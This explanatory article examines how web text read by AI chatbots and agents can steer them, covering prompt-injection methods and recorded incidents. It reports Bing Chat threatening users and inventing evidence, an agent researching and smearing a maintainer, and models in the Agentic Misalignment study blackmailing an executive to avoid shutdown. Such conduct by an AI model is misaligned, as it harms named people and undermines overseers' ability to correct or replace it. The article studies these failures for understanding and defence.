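# What happens when AI models read web text about themselves or about named people

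## How web text reaches a model and what it can change

A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A tool-using model can also call outside functions such as web search, page reading, email or code. Microsoft's Bing Chat gave the general public a model with web search in early 2023, and this is now an ordinary feature of large chatbots. Much of the text they find is about people, and some is about the chatbots themselves, such as reviews, complaints about their behaviour and jokes about their names.

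Web text that a chatbot reads can change its answer. The chatbot may repeat a lie about a real person that it read on a web page, turn hostile to a user whom the press describes as its critic, or follow instructions hidden in a page. These failures are possible because of how a chatbot with search assembles its input, but how often they happen has to be measured.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks such a chatbot, "What do you think of Jane Doe?" Jane Doe is an invented journalist who has written unfavourable articles about AI companies.

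The chatbot's developer supplies a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. It might give the product's name, its manner and the tools it may call. The model continues from the system prompt and the user's question by writing a search query, perhaps "Jane Doe journalist". Ordinary software around the model sends the query to a search engine. A query with different wording, such as "Jane Doe controversy", would bring back other pages.

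The search engine then ranks pages, but a high rank doesn't guarantee that a page is true. As Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for*, anyone who wants to get a page in front of the model can use search engine optimisation.

Next, software fetches the top pages and reduces them to text. Many text extractors ignore the styling that a browser would apply and keep the words, so the model can receive sentences that no human visitor would notice. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Four came through as ordinary page text: those in a block hidden by the styling, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element and a plainly visible note. The other two, in an HTML comment and an image's alternative text, did not come through.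 A human reader saw a £52 subscription, while the model's copy also included an instruction to call the subscription free.

Where instructions can be hidden on a page depends on the product. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in HTML comments, and the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser passed them to the model. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) observed in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that converting a page to plain text also removes the clues that a passage was hidden.

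The extracted passages now join the system prompt and the question in the model's context, which is all the text the model processes when it generates its next words. Adding outside text to the context while answering a question is called retrieval. The retrieved passages may run to thousands of words, compared with seven in the user's question.

The model uses all of that text to write its reply or another query, so text it reads early can steer later searches. When Greshake and colleagues planted an instruction to avoid *The New York Times*, Bing Chat ran follow-up searches and cited articles to support the claim that the newspaper had lost its credibility. One of those articles only reported that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge.

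### Why nothing reliable marks a stranger's text

Developers try to keep the sources of text in a model's context distinct by tagging each part as system prompt, user message or tool output, and by training models to rank these roles. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds of "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Search results and documents are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a similar ranking, the Chain of Command, for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

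OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The German trade site KIberblick reported in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the revision added a section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. It also quoted OpenAI's caveat that models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

These documents describe what a model should do with a stranger's text, but they don't give it a dependable way to recognise that text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparison with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input separately so that the database can never interpret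 it as a command. A language model can't enforce such a separation because it only predicts the next token. David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

The telephone network once had the same flaw. Control signals travelled on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that the flaw could not be fixed until a redesign moved the signals to a separate channel.

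Developers tag text with its role, but the four open models tested in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) identified roles by how the text sounded. The paper wrapped identical web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to read the role from each model's internal activity. Since only the tags varied, the classifier could learn only the trace that a tag leaves. The paper then applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in which the users' messages had been relabelled as tool output. Despite the new tags, the classifier gave a probability of 76–88% that those messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool.

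In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file through a planted command, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The four models are of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and it is not known whether the largest commercial models work the same way.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the limit in mathematical form. Imagine the best possible guesser, who sees one of the model's internal representations and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with equal odds beforehand. The guesser's error rate is

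P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of representations lie. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser still errs 1% of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. For raw word representations the overlap is certain, because a word like "you" has the same one wherever it stands. For the later stages of processing, where surrounding text has shaped the representation, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. So the result is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises perfect separation within such a model. It does not tell us how small the error can get, which is what a user would want to know.

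Work on better markers continues. *LTBD* (2026) trains four special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text without changing the rest of the model. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that training a model to rank its sources and marking the sources in the prompt both depend on a distinction that current models do not robustly maintain.

Models don't obey everything they read. In one of the tests by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, and Saxton's system followed none of the four instructions that reached it. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to familiarity with known attacks. If they are right, new wordings would still be dangerous. Saxton concludes that "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control." In Saxton's setup, a separate program blocks the model from writing, sending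 or running anything once it has read a web page.

That is a sensible protection for files and email. It does very little for Jane Doe, because the harm to her would come from the answer itself, which the model can give without using a tool.

### Three routes of influence

Suppose the search on Jane Doe returns three pages.

A model may take a false claim on the web as fact. For example, an anonymous blogger might falsely write, "Jane Doe lost her last job for inventing quotations." The sentence contains no instruction and has the same form as a true one. If the model repeats it, perhaps with a citation that makes it look researched, it has done roughly what the user wanted, which was to report what is on the web about Jane Doe. The blogger may have put the sentence there for models to find, which would make it a planted claim, or may have confused two people with the same name.

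A perfect boundary between instructions and data would not help here, because the security property that Pant and colleagues define explicitly allows the meaning of outside text to affect what a model does. Without this, search would be useless. Judging who made a claim and who else confirms it could help. Anthropic asks for similar judgement when it wants Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites. Greshake and colleagues foresaw people flooding the web with falsehoods to dominate chatbots' summaries, and worried that users would check an answer less carefully when it came with search results attached.

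Even an accurate news article may lead a model to reply with resentment. Suppose a chatbot reads that Jane Doe published an embarrassing conversation with it and that its developer then restricted it. The article gives the model a character to play and a grievance for that character to hold. Because the model works by continuing text, a resentful reply may be a likely continuation. The system prompt contributes by giving the product's name, which lets the model connect the article with itself. A forum joke that gives the chatbot a sinister second name could have the same effect.

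This can happen without anyone intending it. Greshake and colleagues noted in early 2023 that retrieved text had already accidentally made Bing Chat hostile. The mechanism is less well understood than the other two. Ye and colleagues list a closely related effect among their open questions, asking whether the tone of an enthusiastic product page could carry over into the model's own persona and make it promote the product.

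**An instruction that the model obeys.** The last page contains a line, invisible in a browser, that tells AI assistants to describe Jane Doe as untrustworthy. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in outside content so that a model that reads it will follow it. The person who wrote the line does this without touching the chatbot, and the user who asked about Jane Doe doesn't see the line.

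Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the user typed the malicious prompt. Greshake's team sorted the possible harms into six groups (information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service) and built demonstrations on Bing Chat and their own mock applications. In one, a planted instruction made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The team also thought automated defamation was a plausible use, but published no example because the subject was sensitive.

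Their paper demonstrates that such things were possible with the models of 2023. They kept their pages off the public web, tested Bing Chat through local files in the browser sidebar, and did not measure success rates, though they remarked that their prompts often worked on the first draft.

An instruction lets the attacker choose the outcome, and it can affect how the model uses its tools as well as what it answers. It is also the easiest of the three to look for, because it has to address a machine. A filter that searches for commands would let through both the false blog post and the accurate news article.

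### Retrieval and training

A model can also produce negative claims about Jane Doe with search switched off. Developers train models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its predictions. The model can produce a false accusation from these weights alone, without a source page. Greshake and colleagues mention that ChatGPT wrongly included a law professor in a list of legal scholars accused of sexual harassment and falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had spent time in prison.

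Errors in web text can reach a model's answers faster when the model reads a page while answering than when it is trained on the page. A web page can affect an answer as soon as a search engine lists it, or immediately if the user has it open beside the chatbot. Text in a training collection has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and releases that model. A page also makes up a much larger share of what the model reads when it is one of five search results than when it is one of a vast number of training documents.

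Errors from search and errors from training also last for different lengths of time and need different repairs. If the false blog post disappears or drops in the rankings, the next person to ask about Jane Doe may get an answer without the false claim. Deleting the post doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The developer has to train that model further or block the output, and Jane Doe has no publisher to ask for a correction. Repeating the question with search off is a rough way to tell the two cases apart. An accusation that appears only with search on probably came from a page, but answers vary from run to run, so a single trial is weak evidence.

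Memory features blur this division. Some chatbots save notes from one conversation and read them in the next, so a retrieved passage can affect later conversations even after the original page is gone, without changing the weights. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a mock assistant that saved part of a planted instruction to its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, and then it resumed the pirate accent that the instruction had called for.

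Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks into four classes by how long they last. Some last for a single model call, some last for a session, and some build up across sessions through memory. The fourth class includes attacks that sit in the weights or the training data. Chu found no benchmark that tests either of the last two classes among the 116 papers surveyed, so existing measurements are mostly of short-lived effects.

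### Kinds of evidence

Recorded cases establish that something happened to a real person, but the cause stays uncertain because outsiders rarely have the full context that the model had. Controlled experiments can change one passage and hold the rest fixed, but they use invented people and staged pages. Tests on live products show what the public got on the day of the test. Court records preserve outputs and dates, but only for the few disputes that reach a court. Web measurements count planted instructions whether or not any model follows them. Security tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted. That rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried.

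## Recorded cases of models reading about themselves and their critics

Three incidents between 2023 and 2026 left a fairly detailed public record. Microsoft's Bing Chat called a student a threat after the student had published its rules. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched the web for its own surname and found a meme about "MechaHitler". An agent using the name MJ Rathbun looked up a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code, then published an attack on him. The retrieved text had a different effect in each incident, and the evidence is much better for some parts of these accounts than for others.

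### Bing Chat and the students who published its rules

Microsoft announced its new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, soon got the chatbot to disclose its system prompt through prompt injection, typing the instruction directly into the chat instead of hiding it in a web page. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, also extracted a list of rules and posted a screenshot on Twitter. According to the chatbot, its internal code name was Sydney and the rules forbade it to reveal that name.

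The press soon reported the attack. *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), dates the first Ars Technica article about it to 10 February. From then on, a search for Bing Chat could return news of how someone had tricked it.

Five days after posting the rules, von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that Bing correctly listed publicly available details of his life. It called him talented and curious, but also "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", and it objected to his attempts to expose its secrets, ending with a smiley face. Von Hagen tweeted that Sydney "found out that I tweeted her rules and is not pleased". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 503* preserves that tweet and records that he also quoted the chatbot as saying "My rules are more important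 than not harming you".

The tweet was only days old, so the model can't have learned about it in training and must have got it from its context. A web search is by far the most likely source, though von Hagen could also have mentioned the tweet earlier in the conversation, and neither he nor the press listed the pages that Bing retrieved. The quoted wording also varies. In The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, the chatbot calls him "a threat to my security and privacy". He may have asked more than once, in which case the two versions are weak evidence that the reaction was repeatable.

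In another episode, we know which page the model read because the user chose it. On 13 February, Reddit user mirobin described asking Bing Chat whether it was vulnerable to prompt injection. It said it wasn't. Mirobin then told it to read the Ars Technica article about Liu. By mirobin's account, the chatbot became very hostile, made up article titles and links to prove that the story was a hoax, and ended the conversation. In a new session, mirobin eventually persuaded it that the article was true. When mirobin later re-created the exchange and posted screenshots, the chatbot was "a lot more civil" and merely disagreed with the article.

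Ars Technica checked this, and Benj Edwards reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* that two other people with access ran similar prompts and that Bing Chat rejected the article for both. One of the two was von Hagen, who wasn't quite disinterested. When the testers pointed out that other outlets had reported the same facts, the replies became more defensive. The chatbot called the screenshots fabricated and the article a hoax by someone "who wants to harm me or my service". In one reply, it said it was not a language model and was therefore immune.

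Bing Chat had read an accurate article, denied it, and accused Liu, a student, of faking his evidence. Microsoft had confirmed to The Verge that Liu's method worked and that the rules were real.

A reporter for Tom's Hardware got similar answers and asked the chatbot to justify them. Bing replied that Ars Technica had a low reliability score from Ad Fontes Media, an organisation that rates news outlets, and linked to a page that in fact rated Ars Technica as reliable. Bing then conceded that the technology site ZDNet had high credibility ratings, but refused to trust it because it had reported the same vulnerability. This case bears on the hope that models will learn to weigh their sources, because the chatbot cited reliability ratings but misreported one and disregarded the other, each time in a way that protected its first answer. Much later in the conversation, it admitted that people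 had used prompt injection on it.

Edwards's article about Bing Chat's reaction to an earlier article appeared on 14 February. Three days later, Harrison Dupré reported in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that the chatbot was now attacking Edwards over his article. One reply called him "the culprit and the enemy". A user's experiment had produced a strange answer, Edwards had reported it, and his report had become input for another strange answer, this time directed at him. This could happen without anyone planning it because the chatbot's failures were newsworthy and it could read the news.

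The most extreme language came in a conversation with an Associated Press reporter. Bing complained about past coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. When the reporter asked it to explain itself, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. The published account doesn't establish whether Bing had searched for the coverage or was reacting to the reporter's questions about it.

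Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published on 15 February, attributed the bad replies to chat sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also said that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone, but that this took "a lot of prompting", so most users wouldn't see it. Soon afterwards Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and one reply.

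Neither post mentions the possibility that news articles were triggering the chatbot's behavior. In the first post, Microsoft announced a plan to send the model four times as much "grounding data" (retrieved text) for questions that need direct factual answers. That's a reasonable way to improve financial figures, but a question about a person is also a factual question, and nothing in the post suggests that Microsoft had considered how more retrieved text would affect those answers.

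### Grok 4, its surname and its owner's opinions

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before giving its own. This is the best-documented behaviour of the three incidents because it appears in the search logs.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription and reproducing, on his first attempt, reports that Grok 4 looks up Musk's views before answering. He asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. The interface's log of reasoning and searches showed a statement that Grok had no personal opinions, followed by a web search for Musk's stance and a search of X, Musk's social network, for his posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok's answer was "Israel".

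When another user asked the same question, Grok instead searched X for its own earlier posts on the subject. It found no recent ones, then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and gave the opposite answer, "Palestine".

Willison then looked for an instruction that would explain the Musk searches. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to search for sources representing all parties to a controversy and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok knew xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, so it treated Musk's opinion as relevant when asked for its own. A change of wording supports this. When Willison replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison table, ignoring the request for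 one word.

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists similar searches for Musk's views on abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration. Grok 4 did not search for Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

xAI confirmed the problem on 15 July and disclosed a second one. When a user asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the internet, and its searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme grew out of an earlier scandal over antisemitic posts by Grok. The company's statement doesn't reproduce the resulting answers, though Willison refers to them as "the Hitler surname problem".

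This is the same loop as in Bing's case, except that it passes from one model version to the next. An earlier Grok writes something outrageous, people repeat it until it ranks well in search, and Grok 4 finds it when looking for facts about Grok. The search for Grok's "stance" on Israel could work the same way, because once Willison and the press had published the one-word answers, it could return them as evidence of what Grok believes. The two published answers contradict each other, so the model's opinion might then depend on which article ranked higher.

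xAI made its repairs in steps. By 13 July, The Decoder found a note in the system prompt that following the public statements of Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was in progress. Two days later the company added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, Willison found a stricter rule in the published changes: "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Grok should represent "the identity you already know" and avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

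The new rule should stop the chatbot from taking its name from a meme, but it also covers accurate reporting about the chatbot's behaviour. If a user asks whether Grok really published antisemitic posts in July 2025, the answer is in the newspapers, yet under the rule the model should distrust them. Bing Chat's worst error with the Ars Technica article was to trust its own account of itself over correct outside reports. A rule that directs a model to rely on "your own knowledge" could encourage that error, particularly for events after its training data ends. A narrower rule might direct the model to take its name from its developer and its history from reliable reporting.

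The surname story depends more on xAI's word than the Musk searches do. Evidence for the searches includes logs from several users, a shared link to Willison's full conversation and an admission by xAI. A log of a model's reasoning may not show why it chose an answer, but the search queries show what it looked for. For the surname story, xAI had access to internal records that outsiders lack and little to gain from inventing something embarrassing, though blaming a meme is more comfortable than blaming the model.

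### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

OpenClaw is free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer. A text file called SOUL.md defines the agent's personality. In February 2026 one such agent, MJ Rathbun, was offering code to open-source science projects through the code-sharing site GitHub, including matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month.

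The agent had found a small task on matplotlib's list, which was to replace one function with a faster one. It submitted a change to three files and reported that the operation took 36% less time. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, closed the submission because the project requires a human who understands the code, and because the task was for new human contributors. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it.

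The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it under the closed submission, adding, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh quotes the post at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The post attributed his decision to insecurity, speculated that he feared for his own value as a programmer, and accused him of protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh also found that it presented invented details as fact.

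*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's second post that day, lists commands it ran under the heading "Research the target". One fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, and another fetched the issues and code changes he had submitted to matplotlib. The agent found at least seven accepted performance improvements, including one with a 25% speedup, and based its charge of hypocrisy on comparing that figure with its own 36%. It listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The published commands cover only GitHub, so the account of a wider search rests on his reading of the attack.

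Retrieval had a different role here than with Bing Chat. The pages about Shambaugh were an ordinary record of a programmer's work, with no hostility to AI and no grievance for the agent to adopt. The conflict came from his comment closing the submission, and the retrieved pages gave the agent material for a personal attack. Filtering the pages for planted commands or false claims would have removed nothing from them.

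The agent later apologised, and kept submitting code to other projects.

#### What the operator disclosed

About a week later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in his fourth post. The operator described the project as a social experiment, in which the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to schedule its own work, check for mentions on GitHub and blog frequently. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

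Among several denials in this statement, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context strongly suggests that a "not" is missing, but readers need the operator's word on exactly this point.

The operator also supplied the personality file, which began by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, and not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also had rules against being an "asshole" and against leaking private information, and no line in it called for personal attacks.

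It is uncertain how the file came to read like this. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, the operator said they could not tell which model had introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech. The operator had connected the agent early on to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and assumed that the file had gradually changed there, but there is no version history to confirm this. If so, text from strangers reached the agent first as posts on Moltbook and then, in every later session, as part of its description of itself.

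#### How autonomous the attack was

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

The last possibility looks remote. In his third post, Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. The speed and style of the posts also suggest that software wrote them. The operator's statement uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones.

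This evidence is much weaker on who made the decision than on who produced the text. A person could have sent the machine a one-line order at any time in the 59 hours, and GitHub wouldn't have recorded it. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly behave this way, but pointed out that someone could also trivially prompt an agent into it while staying in full control. The operator's private messages and the model logs would settle the question, but neither is public. The AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown.

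Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable given the evidence he had. The operator's short messages fit the agent's public comments, and the later apology doesn't look like it came from someone who wanted to stir up trouble. But the operator had an obvious interest in playing down their part, and much of the case for autonomy depends on what they chose to disclose.

Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what models do when they read about a critic. If the operator did order it, the incident shows that the model complied with a request to smear someone. It is then only weak evidence about whether a model would write a smear without being told to, after meeting an obstacle and searching the web. Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario hardly matters, because easy and untraceable personal attacks are dangerous either way, and he is right as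 far as the people who may become targets are concerned.

#### New falsehoods from the coverage

In his first post, Shambaugh asked what would happen when an employer's chatbot found the agent's attack on him. A related problem appeared within days, when Ars Technica published a story about the incident with quotations he had never written, including one about how inaccurate AI-written content "can become part of a persistent public record". In his second post, Shambaugh guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot to pull quotes from his blog, which blocks AI systems, and that the chatbot made some up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica took the story down and admitted that the quotations came from AI.

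He also asked several chatbots to research his case, but they often stopped partway. He thought safety filters were reacting to a sensitive subject. Two readers suggested in the comments that the chatbots stopped because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with prompt injection attempts and a special string that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. If they are right, nobody can now repeat the search that a chatbot would have made on the first day.

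### Rival explanations for the hostility

These incidents may show models retaliating after they read about their critics, but other explanations fit some of the facts, and several of them can be true together.

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many quarrels and much fiction about machines that turn on the people who threaten them. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told The Washington Post that Bing's humanlike replies reflected the online conversations in its training data. Imitation accounts well for the tone. Bing's talk of rights, enemies and betrayal sounds like a script that appeared in many versions in its training data, and MJ Rathbun's post follows the conventions of the online "callout", in which a writer publicly exposes someone's bad behaviour.

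Bing must have taken the names Liu and von Hagen from its context, since no story from before February 2023 included them. The most plausible account is that Bing learned the role of the wronged machine from stories in its training data, and retrieval supplied the person who had wronged it. This is nearly impossible for outsiders to test, because they can't remove those stories from the training data and ask again.

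Bing's system prompt told it to keep its code name confidential, and its reply to von Hagen called him a threat to its "confidentiality". That is probably not a coincidence. If a model is told to keep a secret and then reads that someone has published it, its instructions already put it largely in conflict with that person. Edwards also pointed to a rule that Sydney's reasoning should be "rigorous, intelligent, and defensible", which might encourage it to argue. Liu, who had read the rules, was less convinced. He thought the persona had a strong sense of self-worth that nothing in Microsoft's statements implied, and suspected that either the prompt or the training could be responsible.

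MJ Rathbun's personality file seems to explain the agent's behaviour even better, since it has a line about not standing down and the agent refused to stand down. But most people who read the file would not have predicted a researched attack on a named volunteer. To test the line's effect, one could start a hundred agents with the file, reject their code and count the attacks, then repeat the trial without the line. Shambaugh's posts report no such trial. The system prompt is a poor explanation of Grok 4's original behaviour, because Willison checked it and found no instruction to consult Musk.

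**Long conversations.** Microsoft's explanation has some support, because long sessions put more of the chatbot's own replies into its context, and one hostile reply can make the next one more likely. But the Associated Press found Bing defensive after only "a handful" of questions about its mistakes. The surname problem took a single question, and Willison got the Musk search with his first prompt. MJ Rathbun wasn't in a long chat with Shambaugh. Length probably made Bing worse, but even with a limit of five turns, a user can ask about a person and the chatbot can find an article about them.

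**Provocation by users.** Many of the people who posted these conversations were trying to get a reaction. Mirobin set the chatbot up to deny something and then confronted it with proof. The Tom's Hardware reporter asked Bing "who has harmed you", which assumes that someone had. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reported that the technology writer Ben Thompson also got Bing to vow revenge on the German student. These replies are better evidence of what a user can get a chatbot to say than of what it would say unprompted.

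Von Hagen's question is harder to dismiss as provocation, because he asked only what the chatbot knew about him, although he got the idea while joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of them. "What is your surname?" is an innocent question, and Shambaugh had given a routine explanation for closing a routine submission. So provocation can't explain every case, even if it accounts for much of the most quotable material.

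The evidence that retrieved text influenced the model is strong for Grok 4, because the searches appear in the logs and xAI confirmed the cause. It is fairly strong for von Hagen, because his tweet was so recent that the model was unlikely to have encountered it any other way. It is moderate for the Ars Technica article, because the testers supplied an argument along with the page. In MJ Rathbun's case, retrieved text clearly shaped the content of the attack but probably wasn't the reason for it.

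### What a screenshot can establish

Most of what the public knows about Bing Chat's behaviour in February 2023 comes from screenshots. A genuine screenshot proves that the chatbot produced the words in it at least once. Such screenshots were useful at the time because they showed that Microsoft's testing had missed something.

A screenshot usually leaves out the system prompt and the retrieved pages, and often the earlier turns of the conversation, all of which are needed to find out why the model replied as it did. Users can also edit the text on a web page before taking a screenshot. The Washington Post said it could not independently verify some of the screenshots in circulation. Bing's software also deleted some replies as they appeared. The Tom's Hardware reporter remembered a line like "I'll make him regret it", about Liu, but it vanished before he could capture it, and he didn't vouch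 for the exact words.

Asking a chatbot about an earlier conversation doesn't establish what happened, because a new session doesn't contain the text of the old one. When the Associated Press asked Bing to comment on its earlier insults, Bing replied that it didn't recall the conversation and that the events sounded unlikely.

Screenshots are especially poor evidence of how often something happens. About ten people could have something alarming to post because 10,000 tried and one conversation in a thousand turned hostile, or because only 100 tried and one in ten did. A reader who sees ten screenshots can't tell which happened. Microsoft reported that testers gave 71% of the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up", but that figure covers questions of every kind, so it doesn't show the rate for questions about critics.

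Both of Edwards's testers saw Bing Chat reject the Ars Technica article. If it did so in fewer than about 22% of conversations, two rejections out of two would occur less than 5% of the time. So the rejection was probably not a rare event, at least with prompts like theirs in that week. Its severity varied. Bing invented links in mirobin's first conversation but only disagreed in the second, and Edwards found that it sometimes accepted part of the article.

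Even a high rate wouldn't prove that the article was responsible. Testing that requires asking the same questions many times with the article in the context and many times without it, or with an article about a different chatbot. Outsiders couldn't do this properly with Bing Chat because Microsoft controlled the prompt and kept changing the product. Willison's two versions of the Israel question come closest to this. They differ by a few words, and the searches for Musk disappeared when he changed "you" to "one", but he reported a single run of each.

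## Experiments in which an agent reads about its own situation

Researchers who write the whole scenario can change one email, leave everything else the same, and compare the results. Outsiders couldn't make that comparison with Bing Chat.

The best-known study of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. They put models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him.

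### The mailbox and the affair

The system prompt named the model Alex and gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. Alex could read and send email without anyone's approval. Some messages showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe Alex that afternoon and install another model, and others revealed his affair. Nobody asked Alex to do anything about the plan or the affair.

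The idea for the study came from an earlier test in the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude 4. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post about the study, Willison quotes the card's finding that Claude Opus 4 "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" responsible for replacing it.

VentureBeat reported that the 2025 study extended the test to 16 models from several companies, and that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta blackmailed Johnson in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. With 100 runs per model, a rate near 80% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, so the one-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the other two is not meaningful. At least some of the models acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning. Grok 3 Beta wrote that the plan was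 "risky and unethical" but recommended it because time was short and the threat was existential.

Lynch and colleagues then varied Alex's reasons for acting. In one version, the company's new direction conflicted with Alex's goal, but nobody planned to replace Alex. In another, Alex faced replacement, but its goal did not conflict with the company's. Either reason alone made some models misbehave. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

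In this comparison, models that knew an executive's secret used it only after reading something that threatened them or the goal they had been given.

When the system prompt told models not to use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail became much less common but did not disappear. This suggests that adding a line to a model's instructions is not enough to protect the people it reads about, at least with the models of 2025.

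The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, but the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, so they may have differed in other ways. For example, when the model dwells on how contrived the emails look, it might also reason more cautiously in general.

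### Was the model only playing a part?

The scenario is contrived. A real mailbox rarely contains a shutdown order, a secret about the person who gave it and a deadline a few hours away, with little else to read. An agent working in a real mailbox also has more options. Anthropic conceded much of this at the time, including that the tests limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025).

The researchers replied that models from different companies behaved alike, which suggested a general risk rather than one company's mistake. That makes a quirk of Anthropic's training an unlikely cause, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. All 16 models read much the same story and had learned from similar collections of human writing, so a badly designed scenario could mislead them all.

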